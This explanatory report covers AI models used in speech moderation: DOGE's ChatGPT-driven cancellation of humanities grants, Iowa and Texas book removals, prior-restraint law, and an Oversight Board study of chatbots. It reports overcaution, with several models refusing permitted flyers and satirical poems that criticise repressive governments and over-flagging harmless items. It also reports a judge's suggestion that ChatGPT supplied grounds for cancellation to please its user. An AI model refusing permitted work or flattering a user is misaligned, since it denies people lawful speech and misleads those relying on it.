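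*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that, given the same instruction, some models flag many harmless items while others miss many harmful ones. The test used about 1,400 items from seven collections, roughly half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo 2 flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both were small open models, and stronger models did better. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

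Hu also found that the models' error rates barely changed when the test was repeated with different random seeds. Llama would therefore quite predictably flag nearly everything. People could know in advance what such a system would forbid and still have good reason to object to it.

### Asking the model before posting

The strongest reply to the worry about fair warning is that people can consult a model before they speak. A platform could let users submit a draft and see the verdict before posting it, whereas a pedestrian in Jacksonville could not ask every police officer whether an evening walk would count as vagrancy. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court gave some weight to this kind of opportunity, noting that a business facing an unclear regulation may be able to find out what it means by asking. But the Court also said that laws threatening free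 speech generally have to be clearer.

A model may judge posts more consistently than thousands of human reviewers. Their verdict on a post depends partly on who reviews it, while a single model can apply the same interpretation to everyone.

Some evidence suggests that current models are consistent in this way. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models on ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. But ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, and none of these studies compared a model's consistency with that of working moderators on the same posts.

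A model doesn't always give the same answer when it is run twice on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. All ten verdicts matched for 80% of the prompts. Two runs picked at random disagreed 6.4% of the time overall, and 32% of the time on the prompts where the verdicts varied. If moderation worked the same way, a check before posting would wrongly predict about one verdict in sixteen. Most users would never notice, but the errors would fall on borderline posts, and the people who write them have the most reason to check.

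A platform could solve this by saving the answer and honouring it when the user posts. The check would then give fair warning about that post, provided that it used the same model, policy, threshold and account information as the real system, and that asking carried no penalty. If the person who wrote "Every Baptist I've met is a sanctimonious bore" learns from the check that it breaks a rule against disrespect, while "Every sermon I've heard was a bore" does not, they know more about that rule than they could have learned from its text.

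Asking a public chatbot would be a poor substitute for a platform's own check. The chatbot would lack the platform's prompt, as well as the profile and recent posts that a platform may show its own model. The answer could also go out of date without notice, as when GPT-4.1 began refusing more text about Israel in August 2025. A platform that wanted people to rely on its check would have to announce changes to the model as well as the rules.

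Harassers and spammers could use advance checks to find wording that gets through, so platforms have a reason not to offer them. Limiting the number of checks would make this harder, but it would also limit honest users. A government that required people to clear their words with a model before publishing would face a different objection under the case law on prior restraint.

Even a reliable check covers only the submitted draft. A journalist planning a series on prison rape needs to know whether the model will allow the subject before she spends months on it, and a model that approves one paragraph may still reject the next. A clear rule is more useful to her because it covers articles she hasn't written yet.

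Checking a post in advance also doesn't address the concern in *Kolender* about who sets the standard. If a platform used one of the models that Barreto and colleagues tested, a user who checked a rude post that the platform's written policy allows might get an accurate warning that it would be removed, and would probably delete it.

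## What happened when public officials let a chatbot judge books and grants?

The Constitution binds public officials who rely on a chatbot, but not private platforms that do so. American officials have used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants and remove books from school libraries. In 2026, Texas's lieutenant governor used a book list that librarians say was largely produced by AI.

### The humanities grants

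The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work such as scholarly books, archives and museum exhibitions. Outside experts review each application, then the agency's staff and a council of private citizens do. The agency's chair makes the final decision and accepts the council's advice more than nine times in ten. The agency almost never took back a grant. One official with about two decades there could recall only "a couple" of terminations, where the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

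In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created within his executive office to cut spending, ran the process. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued, and in May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it gives an unusually full account of how officials used a chatbot.

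An executive order in January 2025 required agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed, but it did not define DEI. NEH staff went through the grants made under President Biden and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

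Fox used ChatGPT to find reasons to cancel grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He gave it each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the applications.

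ChatGPT answered "Yes" for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitizing Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
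| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials, which affected waste management and building rules |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust | It addresses gender-based violence and amplifies "marginalized voices" |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible but untested, and the prompt itself is a simpler explanation. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or history, and the 120-character limit left ChatGPT little room to say that a connection was weak. Running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI, and without the words "at all", would show how much the wording mattered.

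These examples show that nobody was checking ChatGPT's answers, but not how often the answers were silly, because the judge chose them partly for their absurdity. The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, learned only later that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. When lawyers showed him some of them, he agreed under oath that they did not connect the projects to DEI.

ChatGPT may have had less effect on which grants survived than on the reasons for cancelling them. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40. McMahon found that officials had cancelled 1,057 solely because a process combining staff ratings and ChatGPT answers had linked them to DEI. That leaves roughly 420 cancelled on other grounds, so a "No" from ChatGPT seems to have given a project little protection. McDonald had asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanations made clear they had no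 DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

The grant recipients could not have known any of this from the letters they received. In one version, the agency wrote that it was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and did not mention ChatGPT. In the lawsuit, the government at first produced 27 documents as its complete record. The use of ChatGPT emerged after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

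### Why the government lost

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials had targeted viewpoints. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, as ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports. Finally, DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants because Congress had given it no power over the agency's grantmaking.

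The ruling on authority would have been the same if Fox had read every application himself. McDonald's name appeared on the letters, but DOGE wrote and sent them. McDonald acknowledged in an email to Fox that "it's your decision" whether to keep funding a project.

The First Amendment ruling depended on whose speech the grants paid for. A government may choose its own message and pay people to deliver it. McMahon considered the programme's history, who the public would think was speaking, and how much the government controlled the work. Congress had set up the agency to encourage free inquiry, recipients owned what they wrote, and under the agency's standard terms, funded work did not necessarily represent its views. She concluded that the grants supported private speech, so officials could not withdraw a grant over a viewpoint they disliked.

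The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Holocaust documentary because it concerned "marginalized female voices".

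ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government either. McMahon reasoned that cancelling a project on Roman law could be viewpoint discrimination even though the project expressed no view about diversity, because officials had acted on their *perception* of its viewpoint. McMahon cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a police officer lost his detective post because his superiors wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor, when he was only collecting a campaign sign for his mother. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could sue, because his employer's motive mattered even though it had the facts wrong. By the same reasoning, an agency that uses an unreliable model to find disfavoured opinions is responsible for the false positives as well as the correct matches.

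This part of the ruling may be weakest where it treats selecting projects by subject as discriminating by viewpoint. Fox asked whether a project *related* to DEI, and a book attacking DEI would also relate to it. On appeal, the government could argue that it had declined to fund a topic, which the law treats more leniently than punishing an opinion. But DOGE announced publicly that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which makes its preference fairly plain. McMahon is a trial judge, so the federal appeals court in New York could disagree.

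### Why the ruling does not rest on vagueness

Vagueness was not among the ruling's three grounds, even though an undefined term that officials apply at will seems open to a vagueness challenge. *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) would have made that challenge difficult.

*Finley* arose from a dispute over federal money for provocative art. In 1990, after protests about exhibitions of Robert Mapplethorpe's and Andres Serrano's photographs, Congress told the arts endowment to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs and values when it judged applications. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the provision, arguing that it was too vague and invited officials to reject unpopular views.

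The Supreme Court upheld the provision on its face, declining to strike it down before seeing how officials applied it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the law told officials to consider decency without forbidding them to fund anything. She accepted that the wording was imprecise enough to cause problems in a criminal law, but artists who misjudge the criteria lose only a chance at a subsidy. She wrote that if vague criteria were unconstitutional here, every public scholarship for "excellence" would be too.

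Her argument fits a competition for new grants better than the cancellation of old ones. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the writers who sued the humanities endowment, had already won $60,000 under published criteria for a book about a temple theft. She was relying on the award, and alleged that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her university. A court might be less willing to accept a vague term that officials introduce after people have made plans around a grant, though *Finley* did not address that situation.

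The Supreme Court also warned in *Finley* that officials could not use vague criteria to penalize particular viewpoints, and McMahon relied on that warning. Under the two cases, an agency may ask a model a fairly loose question about quality when it awards new grants, but it may not use a model to find opinions it wants to suppress, even if the question is precise. If Fox had defined DEI carefully, ChatGPT might have spared the Boston Pops and the Roman laws, but the remaining cancellations would still have been unconstitutional under McMahon's reasoning.

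### Nineteen books in Mason City

Iowa's Senate File 496, passed in 2023, requires school libraries to stock only "age-appropriate" material and bars books with descriptions or visual depictions of a "sex act". It exempts religious texts such as the Bible. Educators who break the law can face penalties, including dismissal, according to the publishers' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Win for Iowa Parents after Court Decisions* (2026) presents the law as protecting parental rights and local control.

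That summer, the school district in Mason City, Iowa, had to bring its libraries into compliance before classes began. Staff compiled a list of commonly challenged books. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, then asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. If the answer was yes, the district removed the book. It removed 19 titles from the shelves for grades 7 to 12, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*.

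Exman told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that it was "simply not feasible" to read every book to meet the new requirements. She told the magazine Popular Science that the district had more important things to do than protect children from the books. She saw the method as a defensible way to obey a law she had not asked for. Checking only books that somebody had already challenged limited the number of removals.

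One of the 19 was *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's nonfiction account of a high-school football team in Texas. Bissinger objected that the book depicts no sex acts. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", it classified only four as containing them. The magazine worded its question differently, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large for a method that used one question to decide what happened to each book.

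The district gave ChatGPT the books' titles, not their text, so the answers may have reflected the link between title and controversy that Yu and colleagues describe. Mason City's list included only books that people had challenged, so ChatGPT may partly have been repeating the challengers' complaints, which the district could easily have mistaken for an independent check.

Exman's question in Mason City was also less precise than the law. Iowa's library law uses the criminal code's definition of "sex act", which lists particular kinds of contact. Exman's question used the phrase without the definition, which left what counted up to ChatGPT. In the grants case, by contrast, the term officials gave ChatGPT was already vague.

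Iowa schools have removed many books with no known help from AI. Jensen (2026), in *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books*, a critical commentary on the law, reports that at least nine districts removed George Orwell's *1984* after the law came back into force in April 2026. Johnston, a suburb of Des Moines, removed more than 210 titles, and a book that one district banned often stayed on the shelves in another. Jensen thinks some districts are probably using AI again, but offers no direct evidence. The law's penalties are a more likely common cause of the removals than AI, because an educator can lose a job for keeping a forbidden book but faces no comparable risk for removing a permitted one.

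### The Iowa lawsuit and what remains of *Pico*

Little Village's *Legal challenge to Iowa's school book ban enters a new phase* traces how the law has gone in and out of force since the removals in Mason City. A federal judge blocked the book provision in December 2023, days before enforcement was due to begin. An appeals court lifted the block in August 2024 and told the judge to redo the analysis. He blocked the provision again in March 2025, after finding that the state could not constitutionally apply it to at least several dozen books with obvious literary, political or scientific value. The appeals court lifted that block in April 2026 and in May refused to rehear the case.

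Much of the argument concerned *Island Trees School District v. Pico* (1982), the only Supreme Court case about removing books from school libraries. Members of a Long Island school board got lists of "objectionable" books at a conservative parents' conference. The board then removed several of them, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, against the advice of a committee it had appointed. Students sued. Four justices agreed in substance that a board may not remove books simply because it dislikes their ideas. Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote for the students, but he wanted a trial to establish the board's motives before the Court addressed the constitutional question.

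*Pico* has no majority opinion on the constitutional question because White did not reach it. For decades, many lower courts still treated the four justices' view as guidance. The Eighth Circuit said in *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2026), its April ruling on Iowa's law, that *Pico* contains no First Amendment holding. It cited similar conclusions from the federal appeals courts that cover Texas and Florida. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Pico*, but students in those parts of the country can no longer rely on it.

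The Eighth Circuit instead treated a school library as part of the curriculum. Under a 1988 precedent about a student newspaper, officials may control such speech if their actions are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". The court held that keeping sexual content away from pupils meets that test. It also rejected the complaint that the law was too "amorphous" to apply, because Iowa's definition lists six categories of sex act.

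The Eighth Circuit's ruling gives officials much more freedom over library books than McMahon allowed them over grants. The court held that a school puts its own authority behind the books in its library, whereas McMahon started from the finding that scholars speak for themselves. Asking the same chatbot the same careless question could therefore violate the First Amendment when an agency is judging a historian's grant, but not when a school is judging the historian's book.

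The Iowa ruling may still help challenge sloppy removals, since a law with a precise definition does not require schools to remove books that fall outside it. In July 2026 the publishers filed a narrower complaint about nine books that Penguin Random House says should never have been removed. They include *1984*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and two books from Mason City's list, *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* and Jodi Picoult's *Nineteen Minutes*. Little Village reports that the publishers interpret the April ruling as limiting the law to "reasonably detailed descriptions" of specific sex acts. The court's opinion on the library provisions does not use that phrase, so the publishers still have to persuade a court to accept their interpretation.

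The new complaint concerns high schools in Urbandale, East Union and Nevada, Iowa. It does not challenge the removals in Mason City, and the Eighth Circuit did not consider whether a district may use ChatGPT to apply the law.

### The Texas list

In 2025 Texas passed its own library law, Senate Bill 13, which bars school libraries from holding "indecent" or "profane" material and defines indecent content partly by whether it is "patently offensive". These terms are close to those the Supreme Court found too unclear in the internet law it struck down in *Reno*. That law carried criminal penalties, though, while the Texas law governs what schools put on their own shelves.

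In August 2026 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, announced, "We're coming for the books". He proposed lowering the performance ratings of schools that break the law, according to Serrano (2026) in the Texas Tribune report *Dan Patrick*. At the same news conference he claimed that 80% of the state's school districts were not complying, Ardary (2026) reported for a Dallas television station in *Patrick to Texas school districts*.

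Patrick's campaign used a list of 2,266 books that the American Library Association calls primarily AI-generated. EveryLibrary Action's *LT Gov Dan Patrick Just Lost in Texas, Let's Win In D.C* claims that an activist gave him the list and that he probably never read it. Both organizations oppose the removals, and EveryLibrary Action's claim is partly a guess about what Patrick did. The evidence is much weaker than in the grants case, where the court had the prompt, the answers and Fox's testimony. Confirming that a model produced the Texas list would require similar records, or at least an account from whoever compiled it.

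If a model did produce the list, the list could spread mistakes further than Mason City's method did. If 5% of the entries were wrong, about 113 permitted books would be under suspicion in every Texas district, whereas one librarian's mistake usually affects one library. The list could also distort compliance figures. If Patrick's 80% came from comparing library catalogues with the list, it would measure how many districts owned a listed book, and a district could own several such books without breaking the law.

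School librarians in Texas say they have become hesitant to discuss books or order new ones (DeGuzman, 2026, *Texas librarians hesitant to discuss books, order more, they say*). This resembles the self-censorship that courts worry about when a vague law affects speech. It is hard to tell how much of the hesitation comes from the list. The librarians were already anxious about the state's restrictions, and Patrick's threat to school ratings would worry them even if every entry on the list were correct.

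A student in Texas who objected to a book's removal would have little chance in federal court. In 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Texas overruled its more generous precedent and, as the Eighth Circuit notes, described a library's choice of books as government speech. The school board's motives in *Pico* came under suspicion partly because it relied on an outside group's lists, but such reliance would probably matter little in a Texas case today.

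### Who was responsible, and what they could have done instead

In the grants case, responsibility was easy to assign once the records came out. Fox wrote the prompt, and he and Cavanaugh decided what to do with the answers. Mason City was more open about its method, which Exman explained publicly under her own name. Responsibility is more divided in Texas, where someone compiled the list, Patrick backed it with political pressure, and school districts have to decide whether to remove the books. Patrick can deny responsibility because he didn't remove any books himself, and a district can say that it only followed the list.

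The same tool had lawful uses in each case. Federal law requires recipients of humanities grants to file financial and project reports. NEH staff could have asked a model to find missing reports and reports that did not match the approved project, then checked each one and let the chair decide. A model might also summarize new applications for expert reviewers, using criteria from the statute. If the administration wanted the agency to stop funding certain subjects, it could have asked Congress to change the law. Congress has some power to limit what a programme pays for, as the Supreme Court held in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), a case about family-planning grants.

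Mason City could have given a model the full text of a book and Iowa's definition of a sex act, and asked it to quote any passage that might match. A librarian would then have read those passages in context. For *Friday Night Lights*, the model would have either quoted something for the librarian to check or found nothing. Reading a few quoted passages from each of several dozen books is feasible even in a busy summer. The librarian would also need to read some books in which the model had found nothing, to learn how often it missed a match.

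If each entry on the Texas list gave the passage that supposedly broke the law and the provision it broke, districts could treat the entry as a reason to look at the book, and authors could more easily point out mistakes. Texas librarians, like the model, would still have to decide whether a passage was offensive enough to be "patently offensive", whereas Iowa's definition gives librarians something they can compare with the page.

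## Is speech blocked before anyone sees it a form of prior restraint?

The school officials in Iowa removed books that people had been reading for years. A platform that screens posts as users upload them can block a post before anyone except its author sees it. When a government suppresses speech before publication, American lawyers call it prior restraint, and courts distrust it more than punishment after publication. Whether upload screening counts as prior restraint depends mostly on who decided to screen the posts.

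### Why courts prefer punishment afterwards

In the 1920s Jay Near and Howard Guilford published the Saturday Press, a viciously antisemitic Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police of conniving with gangsters. Its stories helped to convict a local gangster, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*. A judge shut the paper down under a Minnesota law that treated a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 1931 by five votes to four.

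Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who defined liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication. Publishers could still face consequences for what they printed, and Hughes accepted that anyone Near had defamed could sue him for libel. But Minnesota's law made publishers persuade a judge that their charges were true and their motives good, or lose their newspapers. If a legislature could demand that, Hughes wrote, it would be "but a step to a complete system of censorship".

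Punishing speech afterwards also takes more work than blocking it beforehand, which Justice William O. Douglas considered a merit in a later case. A censor only has to withhold approval, while a prosecutor has to prove a crime to a jury, and in the meantime readers can judge the words for themselves.

Hughes allowed exceptions for obscenity, incitement to violence, and wartime information such as the sailing dates of troopships, which a government could stop a newspaper from printing. Platforms screen for some of the same things, so a legally required filter would not be invalid merely because it blocked speech before anyone saw it. Its validity would depend in large part on how someone decided that a particular post was obscene or an incitement.

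Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting, thought Blackstone had meant only the old English system in which an official had to license a text before anyone could print it. Minnesota had acted through a judge, against a newspaper already in circulation. A law that made every post pass a filter before publication would look like prior restraint even by Butler's definition.

### Pressure on a bookseller

Officials can also get books off the shelves without banning them. In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to "encourage morality in youth". Its members voted on which paperbacks and magazines were "objectionable" for people under 18 and sent the lists to distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 notices. The commission typically thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution, and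 said the police had the list too. An officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, which included the bestseller *Peyton Place*, and collected unsold copies from shops.

In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's notices about "objectionable" books as censorship, even though ignoring them would have broken no law. The Court reasoned that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The commission gave publishers no hearing and never explained what "objectionable" meant, and no court reviewed its lists. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene. Adults also lost access to the books. Justice William Brennan wrote that any system of prior restraint comes to the Court with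 "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

The four publishers had brought the case, and Brennan explained that the Court should hear them because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to sue. A platform is in much the same position when an official wants a post removed, since keeping one post matters far less to it than avoiding a fight with the government.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the commission was entitled to state its opinion of a book, and that a distributor who disagreed could ask a court for a ruling or wait for a prosecution. The majority also left officials free to give a distributor genuine advice about obeying the law. An official may therefore tell a platform that a post seems illegal, but may not use threats to get lawful posts removed. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades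 Ago* (2026) argues that this difference still matters because officials continue to restrict speech through intimidation.

### Maryland's film censors

Film was the one medium for which some American states and cities still required advance approval. In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that exhibitors submit films before showing them, and rejected the idea of an absolute right to show every film at least once. Chief Justice Earl Warren, one of four dissenters, feared that the decision could lead to censorship of every form of communication.

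Ronald Freedman then tested the procedure by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Brennan wrote that because "the censor's business is to censor", a censor may care less than a court does about free expression. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, which suggests that the board's mistakes stood whenever nobody challenged them. Those cases don't show how often the board was wrong, because exhibitors presumably went to court only when they expected to win. In the one case whose timing the Court knew, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six, and few exhibitors would go to that trouble for a single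 film.

A state that requires films in advance must therefore provide three safeguards:

1. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected speech.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor has to approve the film or go to court, and any ban before the ruling must be as brief as possible.
3. The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

Brennan pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. It required a hearing one day after both sides had stated their case and a decision within two days of the hearing, and it did not restrain sales before that decision.

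### When the law demands the screening

Suppose a legislature required platforms to run a model over every upload and block posts likely to incite violence. A photographer's post, "Shot three herons before breakfast," scores 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5, so the platform blocks it.

Under *Freedman*, the government would have to prove that the post was unprotected, and the score of 0.7 would not prove that. When violations are rare, many flagged posts are innocent. In the earlier example, 35% of removals were errors. The model would also have to apply the legal test for incitement, which is much narrower than most platforms' rules on violent language. If the law let the platform block first and wait for a complaint, the photographer would have to prove that the post was harmless, as Maryland's exhibitors had to defend their films.

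A model returns a verdict in seconds, while Maryland's board had no time limit. But the deadline in *Freedman* also governs what happens after the censor rejects a post. Once the short period ended, the government would have to release the photographer's post or ask a court to ban it. TikTok's automated tools alone remove about 2 million videos a day. If the government went to court over only one in a thousand of them, it would file 2,000 cases a day.

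A prompt court decision would be even harder to provide. New York's procedure took about three days, and the heron post would lose most of its audience within one day. Brennan recognized this problem with films and suggested that exhibitors could submit them well before the opening, but a post about this morning's protest can't be submitted in advance. Judges also dislike being hurried. Vargas Penagos (2025) recalls in *The digital prior restraint* that in 1971 three Supreme Court justices complained of having less than a week to decide whether newspapers could publish a secret report on the Vietnam War.

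A general screening law would therefore probably fail. A narrower one might survive if the software blocked only exact copies of images that a court had already found illegal, because a judge would have made the decision first. A legislature could also let a model search for suspect posts but require officials to go to court before anyone blocked the posts.

If officials demanded screening without passing a law, *Bantam Books* would apply, but users would have trouble proving what had happened. The publishers in that case had Silverstein's letters to show the court, whereas users would have no such document if a platform quietly lowered its threshold after a call from a senator, even though the change would affect thousands of posts at once. Much official pressure is also too general to count as a threat. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, quotes Theresa May,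 then Britain's prime minister, telling the industry to go "further and faster" in removing prohibited content, including by building automatic filters. An American official could probably make a similar speech without violating the First Amendment if no threat came with it.

### When a company chooses to screen

The First Amendment restricts only the government, and platforms have speech rights of their own, so the photographer could not use *Freedman* against a platform that had chosen its own filter. Applied literally, the case would require a company to persuade a judge before it could decline to publish a post, even though a newspaper editor may reject a letter for any reason. Prior restraint is therefore only an analogy when a platform screens posts voluntarily.

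A platform can still apply some of the reasoning in *Freedman* without involving a court. It can leave doubtful posts up until a person has checked them, which places the burden on the platform. It can promise to publish any held post that nobody has reviewed within an hour. It can also send complaints to someone outside the team that blocked the post.

The analogy is weaker on motive. Maryland's censors gained nothing when a film reached the public, but a platform earns money from what its users post, so it has a commercial reason to avoid blocking too much. Advertisers and regulators may still push it to block more.

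A user can also publish somewhere else. The film distributors in *Freedman* could similarly show a film in most of the country, because only four states and a handful of cities actively censored films. Brennan thought this option made distributors less willing to fight Maryland's censorship, not that it made the censorship harmless. But a ban in Maryland kept the film from audiences there, while people anywhere can read a post on another site. The loss is greater when nearly all of the intended readers use one platform.

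Even when the rules are good, blocking a post at upload has a drawback, because only the author knows it was blocked. If the platform instead removed the post after an hour, some readers might notice and object.

### Would a more accurate filter answer the objection?

*No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem* (Llansó, 2020) argues that filtering would still be a prior restraint even if the models were more accurate. *Freedman* gives this view some support, because the Court reversed the conviction even though everyone agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Court's main concerns, though, were bias, delay and the cost of correcting mistakes. A model that made very few mistakes would remove much of the practical harm, but the government would still have the power to approve speech in advance.

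Existing filters fall well short of that standard. In 2019 an automatic copyright filter removed the Mueller report, the special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Above the Law's *Automated Copyright Filtering Removes Public Domain Mueller Report From Platform* (2019). The report was in the public domain, so anyone was free to copy it.

In 2023, while Parliament was considering the UK's Online Safety Bill, Dan Squires KC and Emma Foubister of Matrix Chambers concluded that its screening measures would amount to prior restraint, because platforms would have to intercept and block messages before users had posted them (Computer Weekly, *Online Safety Bill screening measures amount to ‘prior restraint’*). In their opinion, published in Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Bill Advice* (2023), they warned that companies would block too much, that users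 would have no effective remedy, and that minorities might lose more posts than others without anyone being able to check. The lawyers were advising a group that campaigned against these measures, but the bill did put companies in the same position as Rhode Island's distributors, with more to fear from leaving something up than from taking it down.

European courts are more tolerant of filters. Vargas Penagos classifies upload filters as prior restraints whether the law requires them or a platform chooses them, but European courts scrutinize prior restraints carefully without strongly presuming them invalid. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on Poland's challenge to a copyright law that in effect made large platforms filter uploads. It accepted that they would have to filter automatically, but required a "particularly tight legal framework". In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights went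 further, calling some automatic filtering or moderation after posting "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments, even when no victim has complained.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their own terms. Voluntary filters therefore face legal limits in Europe that they don't face in the United States. This seems a sensible compromise for material that is easy to identify, such as spam. It offers less protection when a platform uses a model to decide whether a joke is hateful, because a court will probably never review the decision.

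### When a chatbot declines to write

A chatbot that refuses a request stops speech even earlier, before anyone has written it. The best evidence about political speech comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board tested whether models were less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it named four targets: an office such as "the King", a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It asked ten models from six companies for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about each target. Five other prompts asked for yes-or-no opinions or for material that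 referred to violence. The Board sent each request five times in March 2026. Of the 14,000 requests in total, 476 failed for technical reasons.

The Board controlled the test fairly carefully. It wrote every request in English so that differences in language skill would not distort the comparison. It sent them from an Australian internet address, told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly, and switched off the extra content filters that the cloud providers offer. CoPE, the small model trained to follow whatever policy it receives, sorted the answers into refusals and compliance. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample. Evasive answers, such as a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism, also counted as refusals.

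On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The 45% refusal rate for China drew the most attention, and Calvert (2026) calls it "whopping" in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Refusal rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
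| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive places and 66% about restrictive ones. One Google model refused nothing and another refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, so a company's general attitude to free speech cannot explain the results.

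Most models refused flyers more often than poems. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked five times for a flyer against each of four leaders. It refused every request about China's president, Xi Jinping, and the Saudi crown prince, but fulfilled every request about Donald Trump and King Charles. Its explanation for refusing the flyer about the crown prince was that it could not criticize him "or any other specific political leader", even though it wrote the flyers against Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy, although the law does not apply to a user in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

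Refusal rates on the other prompts make it less likely that the models are generally reluctant to discuss repressive countries. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group of countries. For requests involving violence, they refused 94% about the permissive countries and 92% about the restrictive ones.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments than permissive ones. Caution seems to explain much of the second result. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick often answered that there was no good reason to protest against restrictive governments, but whenever it answered whether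 to support one, the answer was no, usually on human rights grounds.

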